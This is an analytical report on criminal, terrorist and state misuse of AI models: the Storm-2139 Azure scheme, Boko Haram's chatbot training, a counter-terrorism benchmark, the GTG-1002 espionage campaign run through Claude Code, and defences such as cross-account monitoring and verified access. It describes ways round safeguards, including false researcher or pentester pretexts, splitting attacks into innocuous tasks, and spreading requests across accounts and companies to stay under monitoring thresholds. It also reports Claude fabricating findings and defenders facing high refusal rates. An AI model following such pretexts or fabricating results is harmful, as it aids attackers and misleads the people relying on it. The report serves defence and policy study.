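In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' Azure OpenAI Service accounts to generate images that its rules prohibit. Businesses pay to use OpenAI's models through this service, including the image generator DALL-E. Microsoft traced the activity to stolen API keys, which are strings of characters that programs use in place of passwords. It eventually attributed the scheme to a group it calls Storm-2139. The most complete description is in Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a federal court in Virginia. It contains Microsoft's allegations, not a court's findings.

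Microsoft's blog post on the case, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users, who made the images. Many of the images were sexual and showed celebrities who had not consented. Providers often offered several tiers of service at different prices. In the complaint, Microsoft names four suppliers of the tools and infrastructure, who it believes live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It does not name a fifth supplier, in Austria, or seven users. Microsoft dropped its claims against a sixth supplier, in Illinois, to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, but kept the right to bring them again.

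Customers of the scheme typed a description of the image they wanted into a simple screen, and a relay server run by the suppliers passed it to Microsoft under a stolen key and sent back the result. Microsoft says this design let less skilled people use stolen keys without writing code. The software was also meant to stop Microsoft's service from rewriting prompts, which the service does as a safeguard, and it showed users when a filter had blocked a request. Microsoft alleges this feedback helped the group work out how to get past the filters. The suppliers also allegedly gave customers detailed instructions for producing harmful content and a built-in way to remove the hidden label that marks an image as AI-generated.

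The stolen keys weakened Microsoft's defences as much as any prompt did. Microsoft says its safeguards include classifiers that check both requests and results for sexual, violent and hateful content and for self-harm. It also monitors each customer for repeated violations, has staff review what the system flags, and normally emails the customer before suspending an account. But warnings and suspensions are designed for customers who misuse their own accounts. When the key is stolen, they fall on the victim, and the abuser can move on to another key. Monitoring was still useful, because the prohibited images led Microsoft to the thefts.

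Microsoft told the court that it did not know exactly how the defendants had obtained all the keys, though the thefts looked systematic. In its blog post, Microsoft says the credentials were scraped from public sources, and a later feature on its investigators adds that customers had left them exposed on a public platform. If so, ordinary precautions would have prevented much of this. Microsoft already advised customers to check code for keys before publishing it and to replace keys regularly.

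Storm-2139 is limited evidence of a market in jailbreaks. According to Microsoft, the users did part of the work themselves by revising blocked prompts, sharing ways round the filters and entering thousands of malicious prompts. Three of the seven users in the complaint got into Microsoft's systems but do not appear to have made anything its rules forbid. Microsoft also alleges that the group set up the scheme partly to avoid paying for Microsoft's service, and drained the balances of the customers whose keys it stole. Some buyers may therefore simply have wanted to use an expensive model for free.

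The size of the business is uncertain too. Microsoft alleges thousands of harmful images and asks for damages for at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, but gives no prices or revenue. Someone informing on other people in the scheme emailed Microsoft's lawyers that a single relay had over 3,500 users, but this is weak evidence without confirmation.

### What the lawsuit did

Microsoft first cancelled and replaced the keys, which it says stopped the fraudulent use of those accounts in September 2024. According to Law360's record of the case, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), Microsoft sued on 19 December 2024, and a judge authorised the seizure of a website that Microsoft considered instrumental to the scheme. The court papers became public on 10 January 2025.

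Microsoft saw the group's members immediately start speculating about who the unnamed defendants were and posting personal details of the company's lawyers. The lawyers also received emails from suspected members blaming one another. Microsoft used what it learned to name the four alleged suppliers in February 2025, and announced that it was preparing criminal referrals in the United States and abroad.

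Most of the legal claims depend on the stolen keys. They include computer fraud, racketeering and interference with Microsoft's contracts, none of which would obviously apply to someone who jailbreaks a model through their own paid account. The exception is the copyright claim, in which Microsoft argues that its filtering software is a copyrighted work and that the defendants unlawfully circumvented the technical measures protecting it, partly by getting round the content filters. If a court accepted that reasoning, copyright law might also apply to people who stole nothing. Otherwise, a company whose paying customer jailbreaks a model would mainly have to rely on its contract, and Microsoft's forbids customers to work around technical limits.

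The long-term effect is hard to judge, because nearly everything public about it comes from Microsoft. Microsoft says in *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its actions with entries up to June 2026, that the seizure cut off the group's revenue. The list includes no arrests for Storm-2139 and no measure of how far the abuse fell. It has firmer results for other cases, such as arrests in Nigeria, prison sentences in Egypt and a fall of about 60% in fraudulent sign-ups after one seizure. In its complaint, Microsoft alleged that the defendants had continued the scheme until at least January 2025, months after it replaced the keys, and predicted that they would resume if they obtained more keys.

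There are certainly more keys to steal. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attackers who harvested credentials from exposed AI gateways, the servers through which organisations send requests to their models. Those attackers also installed software to mine cryptocurrency. The attacks didn't involve jailbreaking, but a group like Storm-2139 needs the same kind of credentials.

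### One finder and many users

Sharing a jailbreak spares other users the work of finding one. If a hobbyist spends 50 hours finding a prompt and 1,000 people copy it, the search averages three minutes per user, and each further copy takes almost no effort. The average user's skill is therefore a poor measure of the risk, because once one capable person publishes a method, anyone who can paste text can use it until the developer fixes the problem.

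Fixes spread just as easily, at least for models that a company runs on its own servers. A single OpenAI change to GPT-3.5 cut the success rate of 71% of the famous prompts to below 10% for all users. Developers can read the forums where jailbreaks are shared, so publishing one shortens the time it works. People who want a method to last have a reason to keep it private, as some Discord users did. Sellers have more trouble staying hidden, because customers have to be able to find the product and investigators can find it the same way.

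A person who copies a jailbreak prompt can't use it once it stops working unless they know how to repair it. Selling a service partly solves this problem, because a supplier who runs the software can change the method once for all the customers, who may never notice the fix. The model's refusals to every customer also pass through the supplier's relay, which gives the supplier a better record of what a filter blocks than any single user could build up. But unlike a prompt posted on a forum, a service depends on websites, servers and keys that a company or court can take away.

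Shared and sold jailbreak prompts give people access to a model's answer, which is enough for some harms but not others. Anyone can see whether a fake photograph of a celebrity is convincing, but a beginner who gets a page of malware or chemistry cannot tell whether it is right. The success rates from 2023 do not show how often such answers would work, because Shen and colleagues counted answers without checking this. A beginner needs help from a person as well as a prompt, which is one reason to take seriously the in-person chatbot training that the armed group Boko Haram has given its members.

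## Boko Haram's training in the use of chatbots

Boko Haram is a jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009. It has two rival factions: Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with Islamic State, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS). In July 2026, Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a study of how both factions use chatbots. It draws on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria. Earlier evidence came largely from terrorists' online posts, which are mostly propaganda and reveal little about what they ask chatbots in private.

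The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, according to HSToday's summary of the study, *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They described asking for help with captured weapons, explosives and tactics before an attack, and for advice afterwards on what had gone wrong. Some questions were general or dual-use, but others, such as those about designing explosives, were the kind that refusal training should stop chatbots from answering.

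### How the training arrived

Foreign operatives repeatedly trained ISWAP commanders in person between 2023 and 2025. About 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory attended one session. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) includes a former commander's account of a session in 2023 or 2024, where dozens of members gathered around a big screen. The commander had never seen OpenAI's logo before. The trainers, whom the members called "the white guys", provided laptops with encryption software and VPNs, which hide a user's location.

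The trainers explained how to write prompts and jailbreak chatbots. They also set up accounts and gave follow-up help. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* adds that Islamic State operatives gave some lessons online and supplied paid subscriptions. JAS members said they had also received training, through different jihadist contacts.

The training was more useful than a prompt copied from a forum, because a commander whose method stopped working could ask the trainer for another. Boko Haram also had experienced commanders and was already making bombs, so its members were better placed than novices to judge a chatbot's answers.

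*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes Boko Haram as just the start. Juelich believes that knowledge about AI now spreads between armed groups in the same way that weapons skills and drone expertise have long done. Because Islamic State shares technical skills across its network, Juelich infers that similar training has probably reached its other affiliates. This is plausible, but the interviews cover only one movement in one region.

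### Dedicated units and managed accounts

Both factions created AI units of five to 20 people behind the front line. The units asked the chatbots questions, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and trained other members. They also managed accounts and subscriptions on several platforms, with help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria.

Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the chatbots themselves and instead passed questions up to a commander or an AI unit. Leaders restricted access partly to keep oversight, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026). The arrangement also kept a faction from losing the skill if one expert died or defected.

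Former members said refusals were manageable. "Boys that have received extensive training bypass the restrictions," one former commander told Juelich. Selected users had learned ways around refusals, such as giving the chatbot a false reason for the request. If that failed, they could ask an outside trainer for help or try another company's chatbot. They switched accounts when a company blocked one or when one became risky to use.

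### What the interviews can establish

Former Boko Haram members described practical gains from using AI, including stronger explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. The study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, and Juelich does not claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. A group that has fought for more than 15 years also learns from experience, and the interviews do not show how much of the improvement came from each.

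One episode shows the difficulty of judging how much chatbots helped the fighters. After trenches stopped an ISWAP motorcycle assault on a military base, commanders asked a chatbot how to copy jumps they had seen in a film. Eighteen fighters reportedly died in practice and eight mastered the jump, and a later assault crossed the trenches. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026) tentatively matches this to a raid on the town of Kukawa in November 2024. The Nigerian press report behind that match confirms that motorcycles crossed trenches but doesn't mention AI, and it describes the raid as a defeat for Boko Haram. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes another former fighter who praised AI for its accuracy because "trial and error can kill you", although more fighters died practising the jump than mastered it. A safeguard would have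 done little to protect the base, since a question about jumping a motorcycle is not obviously harmful.

This evidence consists of what people remembered, or chose to tell a researcher, about events at least a year earlier. Interviewees may have credited a chatbot with ideas that came from a trainer. In MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich, who had studied the group for almost a decade, said that such interviews still take a lot of trust-building. The accounts are also more credible because members of two rival factions independently described dedicated units and outside training. Only the chatbot companies' logs could show what the group asked and what the chatbots answered.

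Juelich conducted the interviews in 2025 and 2026, but they mostly concern 2023 and 2024, and only one former militant could describe AI use as recently as 2025, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. The study does not test whether the same methods would work against the latest safeguards. AI companies told the New York Times that their safety measures had improved significantly since then. ASIS International calls this debatable, partly because a Future of Life Institute study found that companies' safety commitments had mostly eroded since 2025. That finding is weak evidence against the companies' claim, because a company can weaken its commitments while improving its filters.

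Some researchers doubt that AI will change terrorism much. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Juelich's findings are consistent with this, since the gains she heard about were improvements to things Boko Haram already did. Her findings fit less well with the view that terrorists use AI only in ad hoc, experimental ways, because groups that are only experimenting do not usually set up units, budgets and access rules. Some former members also said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons in the past, although its use of AI has so far been conventional.

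### A test built from terrorists' requests

Nine days before Juelich's study appeared, the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism published a test of how AI models respond to requests based on real terrorist use. Its report, *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), calls the organisation's Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark the first built specifically for terrorist and violent-extremist misuse. Academics had already run narrower tests. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) mentions one from West Point in 2024, with 2,250 requests across five platforms, and another from 2025 with 3,840 prompts. Neither was part of a regular programme.

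*Guardrails Under Test*, by the new test's director, Hadley (2026), gives the fullest description of it. The pilot tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, on 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of misuse that the organisation had listed. Testers graded nearly 2,500 responses, or about 90 per model. Each prompt was a single question in English, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal. The testers framed each request with an openly harmful purpose, a research purpose or no stated purpose.

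When requests had the same technical content, models complied with 17% if the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% if the user claimed to be a researcher. Hadley's explanation is essentially the problem of competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described in 2023. Hadley says the pilot used no jailbreaks, but falsely claiming to be a researcher is arguably a mild jailbreak.

Some of that rise may be reasonable, because researchers do ask about terrorism and a model that ignored their purpose would produce more false positives. But anyone can claim to be a researcher, and the model can't check. For the most dangerous material, a developer could give access only to people whose identity and work it has verified.

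The testers also graded whether an answer was useful. They used software to run equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person could find in a similar time, and compared this with the model's answer. About a third of responses gave usable help beyond that baseline. This measures capability gain better than counting answers, which is what Shen and colleagues did, but it doesn't show that anyone could carry out an attack with the result.

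Models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they opened with a refusal and then provided the content anyway. A tester who read only the first sentence would have counted those responses as safe. Qi and colleagues found that safety training acts mainly on the opening of a reply, which may help explain why models refused and then complied.

Refusal rates also varied by subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security and certain kinds of planning, which are closer to the everyday work of Boko Haram's AI units. Ordinary people also ask similar questions about these subjects.

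The averages are a poor guide to any particular chatbot. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, while two models from the French company Mistral were near the bottom. The sample also included two models that outsiders had modified to remove their refusals, and these complied with nearly everything. If each model received the same number of prompts, leaving those two out would raise the rate of full refusals from 57% to about 61%.

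Hadley considers the results a lower bound, since real users try again. That seems right for a determined user of the same models, although a company's monitoring, which the pilot did not test, might catch such a user. In October 2026, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported newer research by Tech Against Terrorism in which three in five models failed. Because that figure is a share of models rather than a share of requests that succeeded, it does not show whether safeguards had improved or worsened since the pilot.

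### What a group can do that a lone user cannot

Boko Haram's units could share the work of getting around refusals among trained people and get help from specialists abroad. They also had spare accounts, so a ban caused little disruption. A lone user has to find another method after a refusal and open another account after a ban, and each attempt takes time and gives the company another chance to notice.

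Access to several companies' chatbots helps even a group without much skill, because it needs only one of them to answer. As Juelich told the Washington Examiner, "we are only as strong as the weakest one". Suppose that six chatbots each refuse a certain request 80% of the time, which is about the pilot's average for explosives. If their refusals were independent, the chance that all six would refuse is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The true figure would be higher, because models with similar training tend to refuse similar requests.

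An organised group can also weaken cross-session monitoring by dividing its requests among accounts and companies, so that each record looks less suspicious.

Suppose companies investigate any user who makes 25 suspicious requests in a month, and a group makes 90, spread evenly over three accounts at each of three companies. Each account makes only ten, so nobody investigates. If each company can link the group's accounts on its own service, it sees 30 requests and investigates. But if the group cuts its total to 60, each company sees only 20 even after linking the accounts, and only someone who can combine the companies' records can see that the group is over the threshold.

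Centralised units may be easier to spot than a fighter who occasionally asks about a motorcycle. A few people do the asking for a whole faction, so their accounts should show an unusual mixture of questions about weapons, military tactics and repairs. A company would still need to distinguish these accounts from those of journalists and military historians.

Hadley worries more about individuals who radicalise themselves, often online, than about organised groups. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, linked to more than 70 deaths. Better refusals and monitoring of single accounts matter more against lone attackers, because they may never need a second account.

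### Linking accounts and sharing warnings

OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with law enforcement when it detects misuse. Blocking related accounts is the right response to a group that keeps spare accounts, but the company has to find what the accounts have in common, such as a device, a payment method or a pattern of requests. The VPNs and foreign contacts that Boko Haram used would hide some of these links. Matching accounts too loosely would also block innocent people, since many customers share a VPN or an internet connection. OpenAI did not say how often it finds related accounts or how many it misses.

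Anthropic said that it uses automated safeguards, threat intelligence teams and outside partnerships. Its spokesperson added that "no single company can counter these threats alone", which is plainly true of a group that switches between different companies' chatbots.

Many technology companies already cooperate through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which runs a shared database of hashes, or digital fingerprints of files. When one platform identifies a propaganda video, others can use its hash to recognise copies without exchanging the video itself. Hash matching works poorly for chatbots because two people seeking the same help can write different messages. Heath therefore proposes a new channel, possibly within the forum, through which companies and governments would collect, check and distribute information about jailbreak patterns and other signs of misuse. Heath is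 a red-teaming consultant for OpenAI and Anthropic and runs a company in the field, and so has a commercial interest in some of these recommendations, but the point about hashes doesn't depend on that interest.

Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, has proposed a "fusion center" where officials with security clearance and representatives of AI companies could share information, including what intelligence agencies and field researchers know. Juelich's interviews show why that would be useful. A company might see only a few odd requests from one account, while a researcher knows that foreign trainers are supplying laptops and subscriptions. By combining the two, the company could learn what to look for.

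Such a centre would have to protect classified intelligence, companies' secrets and, presumably, the privacy of customers who turn out to be innocent. It would also not cover companies that did not take part, and a centre built around American officials with security clearances would probably exclude DeepSeek, which is Chinese. Chow reports growing calls for the United States and China to address misuse by terrorists in their talks on AI safety, which may be a more realistic way to reach Chinese developers. Neither the centre nor the talks would produce warnings about an open-weight model that a group runs on its own computers.

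### Testing against trained teams

Most safety tests assume an isolated user. Juelich wants companies to test their systems against "trained groups that share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back". A company could give a red team several accounts, a budget and a few weeks, and tell its members to share what they learn. The company would measure how much useful help the team obtained before staff noticed, and whether banning one account led staff to the others. Outside testers can also work covertly, as the US Government Accountability Office has done, so that staff don't expect them.

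Heath recommends running such exercises regularly with terrorism specialists and keeping some of the results private. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have frameworks for assessing severe risks, but according to Heath, none treats terrorism as a distinct category. The companies do cover it elsewhere. OpenAI includes extremism among the disallowed content it tests for in GPT-5.5, and Anthropic used extremism as a red-teaming scenario for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

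Boko Haram mostly wanted help with conventional weapons and tactics, so a company that tests only for the worst outcomes could miss a group like this for years. The companies can reasonably argue that biological, chemical and cyber attacks deserve the most attention because they could harm far more people, and terrorism overlaps with all of these categories. A separate category for terrorism would still be worth having if it led to tests of repeated attempts and linked accounts, rather than only more questions for a model to refuse.

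## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered a group that was using Claude to break into the computer systems of companies and government agencies, whereas Boko Haram's members had asked chatbots for advice and then acted on it themselves. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The attackers got past Claude's refusal training by claiming to be testing their targets' defences and by dividing each attack into tasks that looked routine.

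### What Claude did

The group used Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and work through long tasks with little supervision. The operators wrote software that split each attack into small jobs, passed them to several copies of Claude and kept track of the results. A person chose the target. Claude then surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value for intelligence. It did this mostly with ordinary open-source security tools.

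Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Human operators made perhaps four to six important decisions in each hacking campaign, such as whether to start exploiting a weakness and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. At the busiest times, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later.

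The estimate appears to leave out the work of building the software. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that this was the hardest part and that people had to do it. Klein thought the attacks would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude. The attackers therefore mainly gained speed and scale, since people who can build such a system probably know how to hack without it.

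The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. SC Media estimates that three to five organisations were breached, a success rate of roughly 10 to 17%, and notes that either good defences or the limits of the AI could explain the low rate.

Claude's errors probably hindered the campaign. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as secret. The operators had to check its results, which slowed them down. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it is a poor long-term safeguard because developers are trying to make their models more reliable for everyone.

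After Anthropic noticed the campaign, it spent ten days working out its full extent, banning accounts as it found them and alerting victims and the authorities. It disclosed the campaign on 13 November. The company has not said when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long the group worked undetected.

### Why the requests looked legitimate

GTG-1002's operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. Many organisations pay such firms to break into their systems and report the weaknesses before a criminal finds them. This is called penetration testing. It involves most of the same steps as a real attack, but the system's owner has agreed to it, which a model has no way to check.

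The claim seems to have mattered. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025) describes asking Claude Code outright for a hacking program, which it refused to write. A single attempt proves little, but in Tech Against Terrorism's larger pilot, models also complied far more often when the user claimed to be a researcher.

The attackers also divided the work, which hid whatever their false claim did not explain. They gave each copy of Claude a technical task that looked legitimate by itself, without the context that would have shown its purpose. The quiz company's assistant, which must help players revise without revealing tonight's answer, has the same weakness. A player could ask whether rivers are worth revising, then African rivers, then long ones. Each reply is ordinary revision advice, but ten yes-or-no replies can narrow 1,000 possible answers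 to one.

In November 2025, Google reported that attackers had used similar pretexts with its Gemini models, posing as security researchers or as students in "capture-the-flag" competitions, where contestants practise hacking on systems set up for the purpose. In one case, Gemini declined to help with a system that the attacker had already compromised, but gave useful information when the attacker claimed to be in a competition. The attacker kept using that story for several weeks. In 2026, Google described groups linked to China and North Korea that began their search for software flaws by asking Gemini to act as a security expert or using similar personas.

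OpenAI's reports show that refusals work better against openly malicious requests. In October 2025, the company described Russian-speaking criminals who had tried to develop malware with ChatGPT. According to IT Brew (2025), OpenAI said its models had refused requests that were "clearly malicious and lacked any legitimate application". That standard does not cover dual-use requests, which made up much of GTG-1002's campaign.

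### Combining models that are each safe

A company might respond by training its model to recognise false pretexts. This would help, but Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that a model can contribute to harm without producing anything harmful. They combined a strong model that refuses malicious requests with a weaker open-weight model that mostly doesn't, using the strong model for the difficult but innocent part of a task and the weaker one for the easy but malicious part.

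In the main experiment, the researchers wanted working programs that contained a deliberate security flaw. They used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. In another experiment, they wanted working scripts for 130 hacking tasks. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, nearly always refused when they asked it directly.

| Task and weaker model | Weaker model alone | Claude 3 Opus alone | Combined |
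|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed program, Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Flawed program, Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Flawed program, Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Hacking script, Mistral 7B | 2.3% | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| Hacking script, Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |

Nearly all the improvement came from Claude's programming, since Llama 2 70B produced the flawed programs only 3.3% of the time when it did both halves of the split task. The weaker model also had to be reasonably capable, as the smaller Llama 2 13B reached only 4% with the same help from Claude.

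The paper's formal definition of misuse explains why a filter on the strong model would not have prevented this. At each turn, the attacker looks at everything so far and chooses a model and a prompt. The attacker wins if some output o satisfies

r(o) = 1

where r is 1 for the malicious outputs the attacker wants and 0 for everything else. In the successful combinations, the output that satisfied this came from the weaker model, which an attacker can run privately. The strong model's company saw only ordinary programming questions and answers with r = 0. To stop the attack at that point, it would have had to block the same questions from everyone.

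The exact percentages are uncertain because another AI model wrote the tasks and GPT-4 judged the results, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 2% to 43%. The models are also old, though Jones and colleagues found that success generally rose when either model in the pair was better.

In GTG-1002's campaign, by contrast, Claude itself tried stolen passwords and extracted private data, so there were harmful actions to refuse, and Anthropic calls what happened a jailbreak. A model that recognized the pretext could have stopped that campaign, but not one in which the attacker used another model for the harmful steps.

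### Doubts about Anthropic's report

Many security researchers were unimpressed by the report, mainly because it lacked indicators of compromise, which are traces such as server addresses that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that it contained no actionable intelligence, and Murray pointed out that defenders could not use it to tell whether the same group had attacked them. The Stack contrasted it with a report that did include indicators, which the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier. Volexity's report covered another suspected Chinese group using language models.

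Klein told CyberScoop in response that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with companies and laboratories that had agreements with it. That was useful to those partners, but everyone else still had to trust the company's account. Anthropic's next threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), lists indicators for several groups, so the company may have accepted the criticism.

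Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done. This is a fair objection to the 80 to 90% estimate, which nobody outside Anthropic can check. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-weight models out of existence. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how governments regulate its rivals, but Meta, which released open-weight models, had a commercial interest in regulation too.

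The attribution to China also drew questions. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American service over a private model, and suspected they wanted the publicity. As evidence for the attribution, Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and a choice of targets that would suit China's Ministry of State Security. The logs also showed that the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday.

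Most of these doubts concern who ran the campaign and how much Claude added to it. The account of how the attackers got Claude to cooperate is less open to doubt, because Google independently described similar false stories that month.

### Putting the parts back together

If no single request reveals the intent, the company needs to monitor activity across sessions. OpenAI (2025) says its own investigations focus on patterns of behaviour instead of isolated interactions. Small pieces of evidence multiply across requests, much as they do in Wolf and colleagues' account of jailbreaks, but here they help the defender instead of the attacker.

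Suppose that one in 10,000 users who ask Claude for help with security work is an attacker, and that attackers make a certain kind of request 1.5 times as often as genuine testers do. One such request raises the odds that a user is an attacker to 1.5 in 10,000, which is too low to justify a ban. If each further request were independent evidence of the same strength, the odds would be about even after 23 requests and about 1,100 to 1 after 40.

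Real requests are not independent of one another, and a careful attacker sends the same ones as a tester would, so a monitor needs other evidence to distinguish the two. A tester normally works within limits agreed with a client, whereas GTG-1002 pursued unrelated organisations in several countries at once. It also sorted stolen data by intelligence value, which a client worried about security would have little reason to want. Both facts were visible only in the combined record of its jobs. Anthropic says that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection.

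Ordinary, harmless requests can help investigators too. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), the same user also asked for help editing status reports on a wider set of covert operations. The contents of those reports helped OpenAI see that the effort was large and sustained.

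Monitoring has to be fast to prevent harm. By the time Anthropic detected GTG-1002, some intrusions had already succeeded, and the company later began prototyping systems for earlier detection. Anthropic also described a 2026 case in which attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In such a case, a human review that takes several days would come too late to protect the data, though it would still help to warn the victim.

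The record can also be misleading or incomplete. In spring 2026, an activist hacker who targeted European political parties and media rotated between stolen API keys, so each part of the campaign was mixed with an innocent customer's traffic. Searching for the same targets or tools across accounts would work better here than reviewing accounts one by one. Some attackers, like Boko Haram, also spread their work across companies, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different stages.

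These problems have become more urgent because the method has spread. Anthropic reports that every class of attacker it investigated between December 2025 and August 2026, from state agencies to lone individuals, had adopted GTG-1002's way of working. Anyone can now download software with many of the functions the group had to build.

### Access for identified defenders

Defenders need many of the same capabilities as attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across leading models. Verified access is meant to reduce these mistaken refusals. The AI company checks who a user is and what work they do, then relaxes its safeguards for that user alone. A false claim in a prompt should then no longer be enough to get the most sensitive help.

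OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak and Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program. Both offer more dangerous capabilities to fewer people:

| Programme and tier | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking fixes | Individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised security testing, advanced research on software flaws | Organisations |
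| Anthropic, Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Penetration testing, developing attack tools | Organisations, up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users |

The difference between tiers can be large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of advanced requests, such as getting around login systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removed the filters around the model but left its refusal training in place, so the model still declined nearly all of these requests. OpenAI had to train the Cyber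 version to refuse less. OpenAI has since become stricter with its newest general models and now relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra only for Red customers.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires individual applicants to provide government photo identification, and they may also have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team applicants must supply evidence such as professional certifications, a redacted test report or public research, and confirm that they run background checks. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. All three tiers still forbid some uses, including extortion, election interference and physical damage.

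Approved accounts are attractive to thieves, so both companies also impose security rules. OpenAI requires individual members to use a physical security key. Anthropic is phasing out API keys for Defense Access. It already requires them to expire within seven days and doesn't allow them in the higher tiers.

### Who is left out, and who might still get in

These rules exclude some legitimate defenders. An independent researcher, however skilled, can join only the lowest tier of either programme. OpenAI initially offered Red to approved individuals too. It no longer takes applications from individuals, but a few have access as exceptions. Anthropic's programme is not open to people on its free plan. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers.

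Anthropic also considers whether an organisation's location means someone could force it to hand over its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police. This caution is reasonable after a campaign that Anthropic attributes to a state, but it could shut out honest defenders who work under an intrusive government.

Mistakes are another problem. OpenAI has apologised to users who lost access through its own error and told them that reapplying would not guarantee they got it back. According to a support reply to one applicant in the OpenAI forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, the earlier version of the programme allowed no retries or appeals. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

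Vetting also can't establish intent, because a real security professional may be a criminal. One attacker in Anthropic's 2026 report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies the attacker had broken into and extorted. Another group included a student who had interned at a Chinese security company. Either might have had a convincing application. Other criminals have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors and trusted access programmes. One attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, trying unsuccessfully to use an unreleased Claude model.

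OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access*, its application form for organisations, that its vetting is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Both companies therefore continue to monitor the people they approve. Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data for this purpose, although some organisations are exempt.

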